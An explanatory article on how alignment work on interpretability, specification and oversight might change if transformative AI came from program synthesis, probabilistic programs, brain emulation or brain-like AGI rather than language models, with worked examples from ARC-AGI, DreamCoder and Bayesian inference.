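# How AI alignment would change if transformative AI did not come from neural networks

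## What would count as AI without neural networks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what the people who build and use them intend, even in situations nobody foresaw. Most of its current methods were developed for neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a different kind of AI to overtake language models, estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that probably more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. His estimate is an impression and isn't based on a survey. If the majority is wrong about the path, some of its methods may not apply to the most powerful systems.

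In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. His more detailed definition gives several ways to qualify, including the ability to do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks behind most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016. The definition is looser than that of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, because a system that only designed experiments would count as transformative if it sped up science enough. It also doesn't specify how the machine works, so a vast collection of hand-written rules would qualify if it had the required effects.

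### How a neural network becomes a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by connection strengths called weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The units sit in layers, each feeding the next. The weights store almost everything the network has learned, and they are set by training on data, not by hand.

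The standard training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces error. Each step changes a weight *w* to *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*, where L is the error, ∂L/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and η is a small step size. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 3 and should output 10 when given 2. It outputs 6, so the squared error is 16, and the rate of change is −16. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 4.6 and the output to 9.2, which reduces the squared error to 0.64. Training a large network repeats this arithmetic many times, for billions of weights at once.

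The layers come to respond to patterns that no programmer chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose early layers detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces and objects.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pre-training, developers show it a passage, compare its guess at the next word or word fragment with the one that follows, and adjust its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It is a form of imitation learning, since the model acquires its behaviour by learning to predict what people wrote. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful.

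Developers then switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives rewards for good ones. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers, or, for mathematics and computer code, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Gradient descent still adjusts the model, but now to increase the reward rather than to match human text more closely. This training also teaches models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. The report, published in February 2026, found that recent gains had come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation during use, and less from size alone.

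### Interpretability, specification and oversight

Three problems take up much of alignment research, and each could look different in a system of another kind.

Interpretability means finding out what a system's internal parts represent and how they produce its behaviour. This is difficult with a neural network because, although all the weights can be inspected, training produces them as numbers without labels.

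A specification is a description, in code, data or words, of what a system should achieve or avoid. A language model's specification includes the text it learned to predict, the human ratings, the automatic checks and the written instructions it receives. Any of these can reward something the developers did not intend.

Oversight means that people, institutions or other AI systems check and correct an AI during its development and after its release. It has to work even where the other two problems remain partly unsolved, as they currently do in every case.

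### What makes a paradigm

Here, a paradigm is a shared way of building AI systems. Paradigms are distinguished by what form the knowledge takes, how it gets into the system, and how much the system works out only when someone runs it. The table compares four fairly pure types on these points. Program synthesis means learning by searching for a program, written in explicit code, that fits examples or a specification. A probabilistic program is code that describes how a random process could produce data, and it can also be used to infer causes from data.

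| System | Form of the knowledge | How it gets there | Work at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Weights | Gradient descent, on text and then on rewards | One pass through the network per word fragment; far more with a long chain of thought |
| Result of program synthesis | Explicit code | Search through candidate programs | Often little, once the search is over |
| Probabilistic program | Code with a graph of probabilities | Human authors or search supply the structure; inference from data fills in the numbers | Fresh inference for each new observation |
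| Traditional chess engine | Rules of thumb in code | Human experts, helped by test games | Examination of a huge number of positions |

These questions are best kept separate because their answers can vary independently. An engineer could find a network's weights by trial and error without gradient descent, and code can come from a person, a search procedure or a language model. The answers also affect different parts of alignment. Interpretability depends mainly on the form of the knowledge, and specification depends mainly on how the system acquires it. Run time matters a good deal for oversight, because inspecting a system before its release reveals only what it already contains, which may be little if the system does most of its work afterwards.

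Some AI systems use no neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), by Nicky Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a purely symbolic system, meaning one that holds its knowledge as explicit code. It solves puzzles by searching for short programs that turn one pixel grid into another. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar rules, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per task. That is a real result, but it is very far from transforming an economy. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They treat "neural" and "symbolic" as the two ends of a spectrum, and most of the serious candidates lie in between.

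### Hard cases

Suppose a delivery company asks a language model to write route-planning software, tests the result, and then runs it without the model. The knowledge in the running system is code that an engineer can read, but a neural network wrote that code, and the network's mistakes or bad intentions may have left traces in it. Removing the network is a useful test. If the planner still works, the system to inspect and supervise from then on is a program. If the software calls the model at every junction, it is a hybrid system, which joins neural networks to explicit code, logic or search. Most AI agents are hybrids in a weak sense, because developers surround a language model with ordinary software that lets it plan and use tools, but hardly anything useful remains without the model. Case and Danger sketch a way to move such systems along the spectrum, by having language models turn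 themselves into hybrids that do more of the work in explicit code.

The chess engine Stockfish is harder to classify. Its core is alpha-beta search, which looks through possible moves and replies and abandons a line once it is clear that the line won't beat an alternative already found. The search needs a score for each position where it stops, and until August 2020 that score came from chess concepts that experts had written into the code. That month, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers added a small neural network that could supply the score instead. They had trained it on evaluations of millions of positions, the kind the engine itself produces after a search of moderate depth. In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, with the rest drawn.

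At that point users could still switch the network off. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, removed the hand-written evaluation. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the developers used hundreds of billions of training positions, all rescored by a network from Leela, a rival engine. The search is still explicit code, and on the best hardware Stockfish 18 could examine more than 500 million positions per second. The engine is therefore both a hybrid and a search-heavy system, meaning one whose ability comes mainly from examining many candidates while it runs. A person can read how it searches but not why it prefers one position to another. Experts once spelled out that judgement by hand, and the developers moved it into the weights because the engine won more games that way.

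Brain emulation raises the opposite difficulty, since an emulation looks like a neural network but need not come from training. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the same internal chain of causes, at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

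An early and much simpler example is a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026) announced that the company Eon Systems had connected a model of the fly's brain to a simulated body. The model used a map of the connections between neurons, a record of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a very simple rule for when a neuron fires. The weights came from counting the synapses, the contact points between neurons. Andregg reports 91% accuracy in behaviour but does not explain in the announcement how the company measured it. Because nobody had scanned the fly's body, the team had to connect brain to body through signals already known to go with particular movements. The simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, because the model's weights do not change.

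If a neural network is strictly defined as one that learns its weights from data, a brain model is not a neural network. Its knowledge still takes the form of unlabelled connection strengths, so it would be about as hard to interpret. The clearer difference is in specification, because developers have no training run in which to reward the behaviour they want. Even this difference may become less clear. Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer software for brain models includes automatic differentiation, which calculates the slopes for gradient descent, so that researchers can fit a model to recordings of real neurons.

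The last case is brain-like AGI, Byrnes's term for a future learning system that uses the human brain's main algorithms and is driven by reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he excludes brain emulation, evolutionary search, and networks that imitate the electrical spikes of real neurons. He calls brain-like AGI "a special case" of machine learning and considers MuZero its closest existing relative. MuZero is a DeepMind game-playing program that learns to predict the consequences of its moves and plans with those predictions. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises the view of the brain behind this idea, in which one part learns from experience, much as a neural network does, and a mostly hardwired part supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning.

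Brain-like AGI is a new kind of machine learning that may well be neural, but it belongs in this discussion because Byrnes has the most developed argument about how a change of paradigm would affect alignment. The system he expects could keep knowledge in the same form as today, but reward would replace imitation as the source of competent behaviour, and the system would keep changing its own weights as it worked. Byrnes thinks this would make its goals much harder to get right, and that the system would need far less computing power than people now assume. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, a later conversation prompted by how capable and friendly Claude Code had become, brain-like AGI was still his candidate for a qualitatively different next generation.

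### Replacing transformers, language models or neural networks

Going beyond language models doesn't require going beyond neural networks, but public debate often treats them as the same thing. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander suggests asking how new a paradigm people have in mind. He arranges the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning (training networks with many layers) around 2010, the transformer in 2017 and chatbots in 2022. A future system could branch off at any of these points, and the earlier the branch, the less it would share with the models alignment researchers study today.

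The latest branch would replace only the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, which uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of its input. Sebastian Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* surveys several alternatives. Some replace part of the attention mechanism with one that needs less computation, and others refine a whole passage in rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Alignment methods would need adapting, but they would still apply to neural networks trained on text.

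Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said in an April 2026 lecture that large language models are not the future of AI (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He favours systems built around a world model, which predicts what happens next or what an action would cause, and which they would learn from video and other sensory input. His approach would replace the language model but keep the neural network, which is also how Astral Codex Ten reads him. It would still be a large change for alignment, because a system that learned from video would have much less human writing to imitate and might not reason in words that a supervisor could read.

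Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, expects a hybrid that combines deep learning with something else. The weights disappear only at the far end of the spectrum, in systems like AlexNot. LeCun's lecture is therefore poor evidence that neural networks will fall out of use, although people often cite such remarks that way.

People disagree about whether moving away from today's methods would make AI safer. Some expect it would. Case and Danger describe AlexNot's reasoning as entirely readable and verifiable, and LeCun, in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, asks for machines that are "controllable and safe by design" without depending on fine-tuning. Others would expect little change, because people would still have to say what they want and check that they got it. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be more dangerous, mainly because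 it would no longer imitate people, and he credits that imitation for the mostly decent behaviour of today's models. He and LeCun both have in mind systems that would probably still be neural networks, so their arguments apply to explicit programs and probability models only where their reasons do not depend on weights.

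## Program synthesis: learning by writing code

A system that learns explicit programs is about as far from a neural network as machine learning gets. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) says that the specification in program synthesis was traditionally a set of strict logical requirements. In AI research, it is more often a handful of examples.

The method needs a small programming language, whose basic instructions researchers call primitives. Suppose the language has five, which act on lists of numbers: sort into ascending order, reverse, drop the first item, drop the second item, and double every item. A user gives one example, in which [3, 1, 2] becomes [6, 4]. The system runs the five programs of length one on the input, then the 25 of length two. "Double every item, then drop the second" produces [6, 4], so it passes.

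The user may instead have wanted to discard the smallest number, double the others and list them from largest to smallest. A second example, in which [5, 9, 4, 7] becomes [18, 14, 10], rules out the first program. The search continues until it reaches "sort, drop the first item, reverse, double", which fits both examples. This language has only 780 programs of up to four instructions, so a computer finds the answer at once. The first program did everything the user had asked for up to that point, so it wasn't a malfunction. The examples are the specification, and many different programs can fit a few examples.

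### Why short programs are better guesses

More examples don't remove the problem entirely. A program could store every answer it has seen and pass every test, yet have nothing to offer for a new list. Program synthesis systems usually deal with this by preferring short programs. They measure a program by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it down. When the data may contain errors, the quantity to minimise is

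L(program) + L(data given the program),

where the second term is the number of bits needed to correct the program's mistakes.

For example, suppose a language has 16 primitives, so that each choice of primitive takes log₂16 = 4 bits, and a puzzle's answer is a grid of 100 squares in 10 colours. Storing the grid square by square takes about 332 bits. A six-instruction program that draws it perfectly takes 24. A three-instruction program that gets five squares wrong takes only 12, but each correction must give a position and a colour, which adds about 10 bits, for a total of about 62. The six-instruction program is therefore the shortest of the three descriptions, and it saves more bits over plain storage with every further example it explains.

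The same rule can be stated in terms of probability. If a program of length L starts with a probability of 2^−L, each extra bit halves that probability, and the program with the smallest total is also the most probable one given the data. AlexNot, the purely symbolic puzzle-solver by Case and Danger, applies this principle by weighing each candidate's complexity against its errors. It keeps a range of good programs instead of committing to one.

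A program's length depends on the language, however. If "mirror the grid" is a primitive, it takes 4 bits. If it isn't, the system has to build it from smaller pieces and assigns it a lower probability. Whoever chooses the primitives therefore also decides which explanations count as simple.

### The cost of search

The number of programs grows exponentially with their length. With 16 primitives, there are 16⁶ (about 17 million) programs of length 6 and 16¹⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) of length 10. A guide that rules out half the options at each step cuts the number of length-10 programs about a thousandfold, to 8¹⁰ (about 1.07 billion). The table shows how long a computer would take to try them all at a million programs per second.

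| Program length | No guide: 16 options per step | Guide leaves 8 options | Guide leaves 2 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 seconds | 0.3 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 10 | 13 days | 18 minutes | About a millisecond |
| 20 | 38 billion years | 37,000 years | 1 second |

A guide that halves the options helps a great deal with programs of length 10 but hardly at all with programs of length 20. The guide also has to be reliable. If it keeps the correct primitive 95% of the time at each step, the chance that the correct program is still in the search is about 60% after ten steps and about 36% after twenty. A safer guide ranks the options without excluding any, so a bad guess delays finding the correct program but doesn't rule it out.

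Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* surveys the main ways to guide the search for a program without learning. One family of techniques starts with an outline of a program and fills in the details, using logic to discard any partial program that can't meet the specification. Another starts with small working programs and combines them into larger ones. Genetic programming keeps a pool of candidates, alters them at random and mixes their parts. These methods work best on problems with tight logical requirements, which rule out many candidates. A few input-output examples rule out far fewer, so the search soon becomes too large for a computer.

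Much of the progress has therefore come from neural networks that guide the search. RobustFill, an early one, took in the examples and assigned probabilities to possible programs, so that the search could try the most likely ones first. The finished program may run without the network, but when several programs pass the tests, the network helps determine which one the search reaches first.

### DreamCoder and what followed

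In 2021 Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented DreamCoder, a system that learns how to guide its search for programs and improves the language it searches in. Diehl's *Program Synthesis* describes a cycle of "wake" and "sleep" phases. In the wake phase, the system searches for programs that solve a collection of problems. In the sleep phase, it turns recurring patterns in its solutions into new functions and adds them to its library. It also trains a neural network to guide the next search. Each round starts with a richer language and a better guide, so the system may be able to solve problems it couldn't before.

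Description length determines which functions are worth keeping. Suppose a six-instruction pattern appears in ten solutions. Writing it out each time takes 60 instructions. Defining it once in the library takes six instructions, plus one for each of the ten uses, for a total of 16.

The library also shortens the search. If a problem's solution takes 12 steps, each using one of the original 16 primitives, there are about 280 trillion programs of that length. If the system has added four functions to its library and can now write the solution in five steps, it has 20 options at each step but only 3.2 million programs to try. In one demonstration that Chaudhuri reproduces, DreamCoder had to find programs that fitted data simulated from physics equations. It started with basic list operations and arithmetic, and built up functions for adding vectors, taking dot products and applying inverse-square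 laws, which it could reuse in later problems.

Later systems kept the cycle of proposing, testing and learning. The biggest change was that a language model trained on large amounts of existing code could replace the small network that guided DreamCoder's search. SOAR fine-tunes a language model on the records of its own searches and needs no hand-made programming language. It won an award in 2025 from ARC Prize, an organisation that runs contests in abstract reasoning.

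Other researchers moved the programs into neural network weights. CompressARC, another of the 2025 prizewinners, applies the principle of description length to a neural network that it trains on a single puzzle, with no other data. In its analysis of that year's contest, ARC Prize describes a group of methods that train weights to represent a program for solving a task, using the same loop of trial and refinement as program synthesis. The result is again a set of unlabelled numbers, so any safety advantage of explicit code would be lost.

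### AlexNot and the ARC-AGI tests

The standard test for these ideas is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance. Each puzzle also gives very few examples for ordinary deep learning to learn from. The rules use only concepts that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement, and same or different. According to Case and Danger, most people can solve most of the puzzles, and a typical attempt takes 2.3 minutes. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, dropped the puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle.

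AlexNot tries to solve these puzzles with an evolutionary search over short programs. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search by looking for the kind of regularity a person would notice, so AlexNot uses no neural network, even as a guide. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per puzzle, over 5,000 times less than the leading contest entries of 2025.

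A combination of AlexNot and NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. NVARC had won with 24.03%, so the symbolic system seems to have solved puzzles that the neural system missed. The gap may not measure AlexNot's contribution exactly, since the two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles.

All these figures depend on which puzzles were used. The organisers publish one set, use a semi-private set to test commercial models, and keep a private set for contest entries that run offline. Developers can adjust a system to the published puzzles, sometimes without meaning to, and the sets may differ in difficulty. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that, on the newest version of the test, one OpenAI model scored 13.33%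 on the public set (by coincidence, the same as AlexNot's score) and 7.78% on the semi-private set. Case and Danger consider AlexNot's public score comparable to the top three private scores of 2025. It is close to the third-place score, which the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives as 12.64%, but only a little over half the winner's. With 120 puzzles in the public set, chance could shift a score like AlexNot's by several percentage points.

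By late 2026 the best systems scored far higher. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Chen's system may not be purely neural, since Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to symbolic reasoning and doesn't explain how the system works. Faisal also mentions a much smaller model, with 76 million weights and no earlier training, that reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is still above the score of AlexNot and NVARC together.

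ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules, and even the goal, by acting. When Chollet (2026) presented it in March, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. By December, according to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% under the standard test conditions, which let a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under those conditions and 100% when its hidden reasoning also carried over from one move to the next. Case and Danger have published only design sketches for a version of AlexNot that could play such games.

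AlexNot therefore does not match the best neural systems, but it shows that a search over explicit code, with no neural network, can solve some unfamiliar problems very cheaply. A second version rediscovers known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse and noisy measurements, so the approach isn't limited to coloured grids. Case and Danger favour combining neural and symbolic methods, and AlexNot's combined score with NVARC is better evidence for this than its score alone.

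### Chollet's case and his company Ndea

Chollet has made the best-known case for giving program synthesis a larger role. He distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A network trained on enough examples can be highly skilled without being efficient in this way. He thinks a program can capture a rule from a few examples and apply it to cases that look nothing like them. Program search has always been too slow to exploit this advantage, but deep learning could speed it up.

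In January 2025 Chollet announced a company, Ndea, to pursue the idea. The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns like humans* reported that he presented it as a different route to AI capable of invention. On its home page, Ndea compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012. It says that every leading AI laboratory has begun to explore the technique, but that most see it as a small part of what general intelligence requires, whereas Ndea considers it as important as deep learning.

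The comparison with 2012 is generous to program synthesis without neural networks, which has had no victory comparable to AlexNet's that year. AlexNet, whose name AlexNot plays on, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Chollet's aims have since become more radical. In a podcast that Ndea publicised in April 2026, he spoke of building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", based on a method he calls Symbolic Descent. The name suggests a counterpart to gradient descent that would improve symbolic programs instead of weights. Such a method would matter more for alignment than using a neural network to guide program search, because it could remove neural networks from the learning process as well as the finished system.

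*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, van Hoof and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper co-written by Clément Bonnet of Ndea, takes a different direction and keeps neural networks at the centre. In the classic approach, people have to design the programming language by hand, and it may be of no use in another field. As the title indicates, the paper addresses this with languages that a neural network interprets and a search that uses gradients. Bonnet's three co-authors work at universities, so the paper may not represent Ndea's main line of research. If a network determines what each instruction does, having the program is no longer enough to know how it will behave.

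The results on ARC-AGI-3 are mixed evidence for Chollet's view. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, says the organisers had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people to solve a game. In the run it analysed, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. A neural network therefore matched people on something close to Chollet's own measure of intelligence, although it had a vast amount of training before it played the games.

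However, the way Astra played supports part of Chollet's view. In its notes, it described the games as logical rules, using a compact shorthand it had made up, and when the testers let it run code, it wrote its own planning software. Chollet seems to have been right that unfamiliar problems call for something like a program, but it is much less clear that writing one requires a new kind of machine.

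### Perception and common sense

The oldest objection to program synthesis is that much of what an intelligent system has to know may not be expressible as a short program. Chaudhuri and colleagues, who are sympathetic to symbolic methods, list reasons why data-driven AI overtook them. Rules and logic were bad at expressing uncertain or ambiguous knowledge, classical systems could not handle sensory input, and the computation needed for search limited how far planning and theorem-proving could scale.

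A program that tells whether a photograph contains a chair would have to cope with stools, shadows, odd angles and chairs half hidden behind tables, and nobody has found a compact rule for this. If the shortest adequate program is a million bits long, writing it in a language of 16 primitives takes 250,000 choices. A preference for short programs is little help with a rule of that size, and no guide in the table above would make the search feasible. Common sense may be similar. It is easy to state that people don't usually want their furniture moved while they are sitting on it, but there are a great many such facts, and they all have exceptions.

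ARC-AGI can't settle this question, because Chollet designed the tests to avoid language and outside knowledge. The solver also receives each picture as a grid of numbers, which removes most of the perception problem.

Chaudhuri describes a study of laboratory mice with a similar limitation. A system called NEAR learned a short program to detect when one mouse was sniffing another. The program classifies the behaviour as sniffing if the mice are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy was 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network, which is a small loss for a rule that fits in a sentence. But the program worked from measurements of distance and acceleration, so something else had already done the perceptual work of extracting those numbers from the video.

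Even on ARC-AGI, code is not always the best language for a rule. Berman's system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again swapping Python for English*, replaces Python programs with English instructions. A language model writes 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle, and if none is perfect, the system revises and combines the best ones. This is still the search loop used in program synthesis. But an English instruction can be short only because the language model that carries it out has already learned what the words mean, and that knowledge is stored in its weights.

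Supporters of program synthesis have two replies. The first is that a growing library, like DreamCoder's, might eventually let programs express complicated concepts briefly, much as a programmer can call a function without knowing the thousands of lines behind it. So far this has worked in fairly narrow fields, and nobody has shown that a library could grow to cover everyday life. The second reply, which Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend, is to use a neural network for perception and explicit code to reason about the results. This is much more practical, but the system is no longer purely symbolic. If the network mistakes a person for furniture, even a correct program will act on that mistake.

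## Probabilistic programs: explicit models of uncertainty

A program that can represent uncertainty may do less harm when it misperceives something. If it assigns a 70% chance that an object is furniture and a 30% chance that it is a person, it can check again before moving the object. A probabilistic program makes this uncertainty explicit. Its code describes how the data could have arisen, and inference works backwards from the observed data to the probable causes.

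Staton's *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning* gives the example of a poll in which 51 of 100 people favour a candidate. The program picks the candidate's true share of the vote at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. It then generates 100 answers from voters with that share and records whether the share is above half. To find the chance of victory, a computer runs the program millions of times and keeps only the runs with exactly 51 answers in favour. The candidate wins in 58% of those. An analyst who expected a close race could build in that expectation by editing one line, which would move the figure nearer 50%.

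### Bayes' rule and the number game

Bayes' rule gives the exact answer that this filtering approximates. For a hypothesis h and data X, it is

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Dividing by the sum over all hypotheses makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

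The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's "number game" is a standard illustration. A hidden rule covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64. The rule "powers of two from 2 to 64" covers 6 numbers, and "even numbers up to 100" covers 50. If the examples are picked at random from the numbers the rule covers, these four have a probability of (1/6)⁴ under the first rule and (1/50)⁴ under the second. They are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times as likely under powers of two. If "even numbers" was ten times as likely beforehand, the odds are still about 480 to 1 in favour of powers of two.

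| Examples seen | Odds for powers of two, from the data alone | Odds if "even numbers" started ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | About 4,800 to 1 | About 480 to 1 |

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) calls this preference for the narrower rule the size principle. It is separate from the preference for short programs, which belongs in the prior, and can outweigh that preference given enough examples. To judge a new number, the model averages the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their probabilities. With only these two rules, 24 would have about a 0.2% chance of belonging. According to *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), however, people still find 24 plausible after these four examples, but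 think 23 extremely unlikely.

Tenenbaum's full model has 5,084 hypotheses but still doesn't capture everything people do. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained first to copy this model and then on people's answers. The transformer predicted people's answers better than the original model did, partly by giving more weight to odd and even numbers and to numbers with the same last digit. Although this result is about psychology, it shows how hard it is to write down a complete set of hypotheses and priors by hand, even for a game with 100 numbers.

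### How computers run the story backwards

Throwing away failed runs soon becomes impractical. In the poll, the program keeps about one run in 101. If the pollsters survey 100 people in each of ten regions and the program handles the regions together, a run has to match all ten results, which happens about once in 10²⁰ runs. If the regions are independent, the computer can treat each one separately, which takes about ten times as much computation as a single poll. But a national swing would link the regions, so the computer could no longer treat them separately.

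Applying Bayes' rule exactly doesn't avoid the problem. With 30 possible causes that are each present or absent, the sum has over a billion terms, and each additional cause doubles that number. Practical methods therefore approximate the sum.

The simplest improvement is importance sampling, which Becker, Huot and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programming with Vectorized Programmable Inference*, describe as guessing and checking. The guesses come from a "proposal", which can be any procedure that suggests possible causes. Each guess x receives the weight

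w = p(x, data) / q(x)

where p is the probability of the guess and the data together under the program, and q is the probability that the proposal would suggest that guess. Dividing by q corrects for the proposal's bias, so a guess that comes up three times too often counts for a third as much. Sequential Monte Carlo does this in stages. The computer keeps a population of partial guesses, called particles. After each stage it deletes those with low weights and copies those with high ones, so that most of the work goes into promising explanations.

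A good proposal can save a lot of computation. Becker and colleagues built GenJAX, a probabilistic programming language from MIT that runs many guesses in parallel on graphics processors. In one test, a simulated robot had to work out its position on a known map from noisy distance measurements. Two versions of the program used 200 particles and took 51 and 135 milliseconds. A third version first compared a grid of possible positions with the measurements. It needed five particles and 2.4 milliseconds, and was more accurate than the other two.

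A neural network can also learn to make the proposals, as in DreamCoder. Because the weights on its proposals correct for its bias, a poor network mainly slows the search. This correction is only complete with unlimited proposals. If the network almost never proposes the true explanation, the computer may stop before considering it.

The amount of computation needed depends on how a model's parts are connected as well as how many there are. Becker and colleagues ran the Game of Life backwards, in which each square on a grid lives or dies according to its eight neighbours. Their board had about a million squares, so there were about 2^1,000,000 possible earlier states. Because each square interacts only with those nearby, the computer could update large groups of them at once. In 2.8 seconds it found an earlier state that reproduced about 93% of the target picture. A model of a person's beliefs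 or of an economy would have many more long-range connections, and nobody has a comparable shortcut for those.

### Handwritten characters

The best-known early success was Bayesian Program Learning, which Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum presented in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* in 2015. It represents a handwritten character as a small program that picks simple pen strokes, joins them into larger parts, arranges the parts and draws the result with some random variation. Given one image of an unfamiliar character, it infers which program probably produced the image. It can then recognise other examples of the character or draw new ones.

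In the main test, the system saw one character and had to find its match among 20 from the same alphabet. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), a progress report by the same researchers, gives the system's error rate as 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a simple neural network. The human error rate is probably too high, since the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate. Judges who tried to tell the system's drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

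The system also needed little training data. With 5 background alphabets instead of 30, its error rate stayed near 4%, while a newer neural network's rose from about 14% to about 30%. By 2018 another network had reached 1.5%, but it used many more training characters, some of which the researchers made by rotating or distorting others. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still described Bayesian Program Learning as the long-standing record holder on the hardest version of the test, which didn't allow such extra data.

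Much of this efficiency came from knowledge the researchers had built in. They knew that people draw characters with pens, and they trained the system on recordings of people drawing as well as on finished images. Using knowledge this way is legitimate, but someone has to supply new knowledge for each new subject.

### The systems of 2025 and 2026

In recent systems, a language model often supplies this knowledge by writing the program, which also narrows the search for one. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) notes that this search can be a major bottleneck here too.

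*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to learn how two Atari games work. A language model used less than a minute of gameplay to write hundreds of small Python programs, each describing one regularity. One program might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system turns each program's prediction into a probability distribution, raises it to the power of a learned weight, and multiplies the results together. A program that makes no prediction about a feature assigns equal probability to all its values, so it leaves the other programs' predictions unchanged.

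PoE-World's complete world model can run to more than 4,000 lines. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game known to be hard for AI, an agent that planned with the model collected the first key and scored 100 points. A standard neural method scored nothing even after 20 million steps of practice. In *Pong*, the agent lost by about 12 points on average, while the neural method lost by 21 after 100,000 steps but won by 17 after 20 million. PoE-World learned much faster than the neural method but played *Pong* much worse than the fully trained network. It also relied on separate software to identify the objects on the screen, and the researchers had to repair that software's output by hand for each game. *CASSANDRA* (2026) notes that such models have not been tested in complex, highly random environments.

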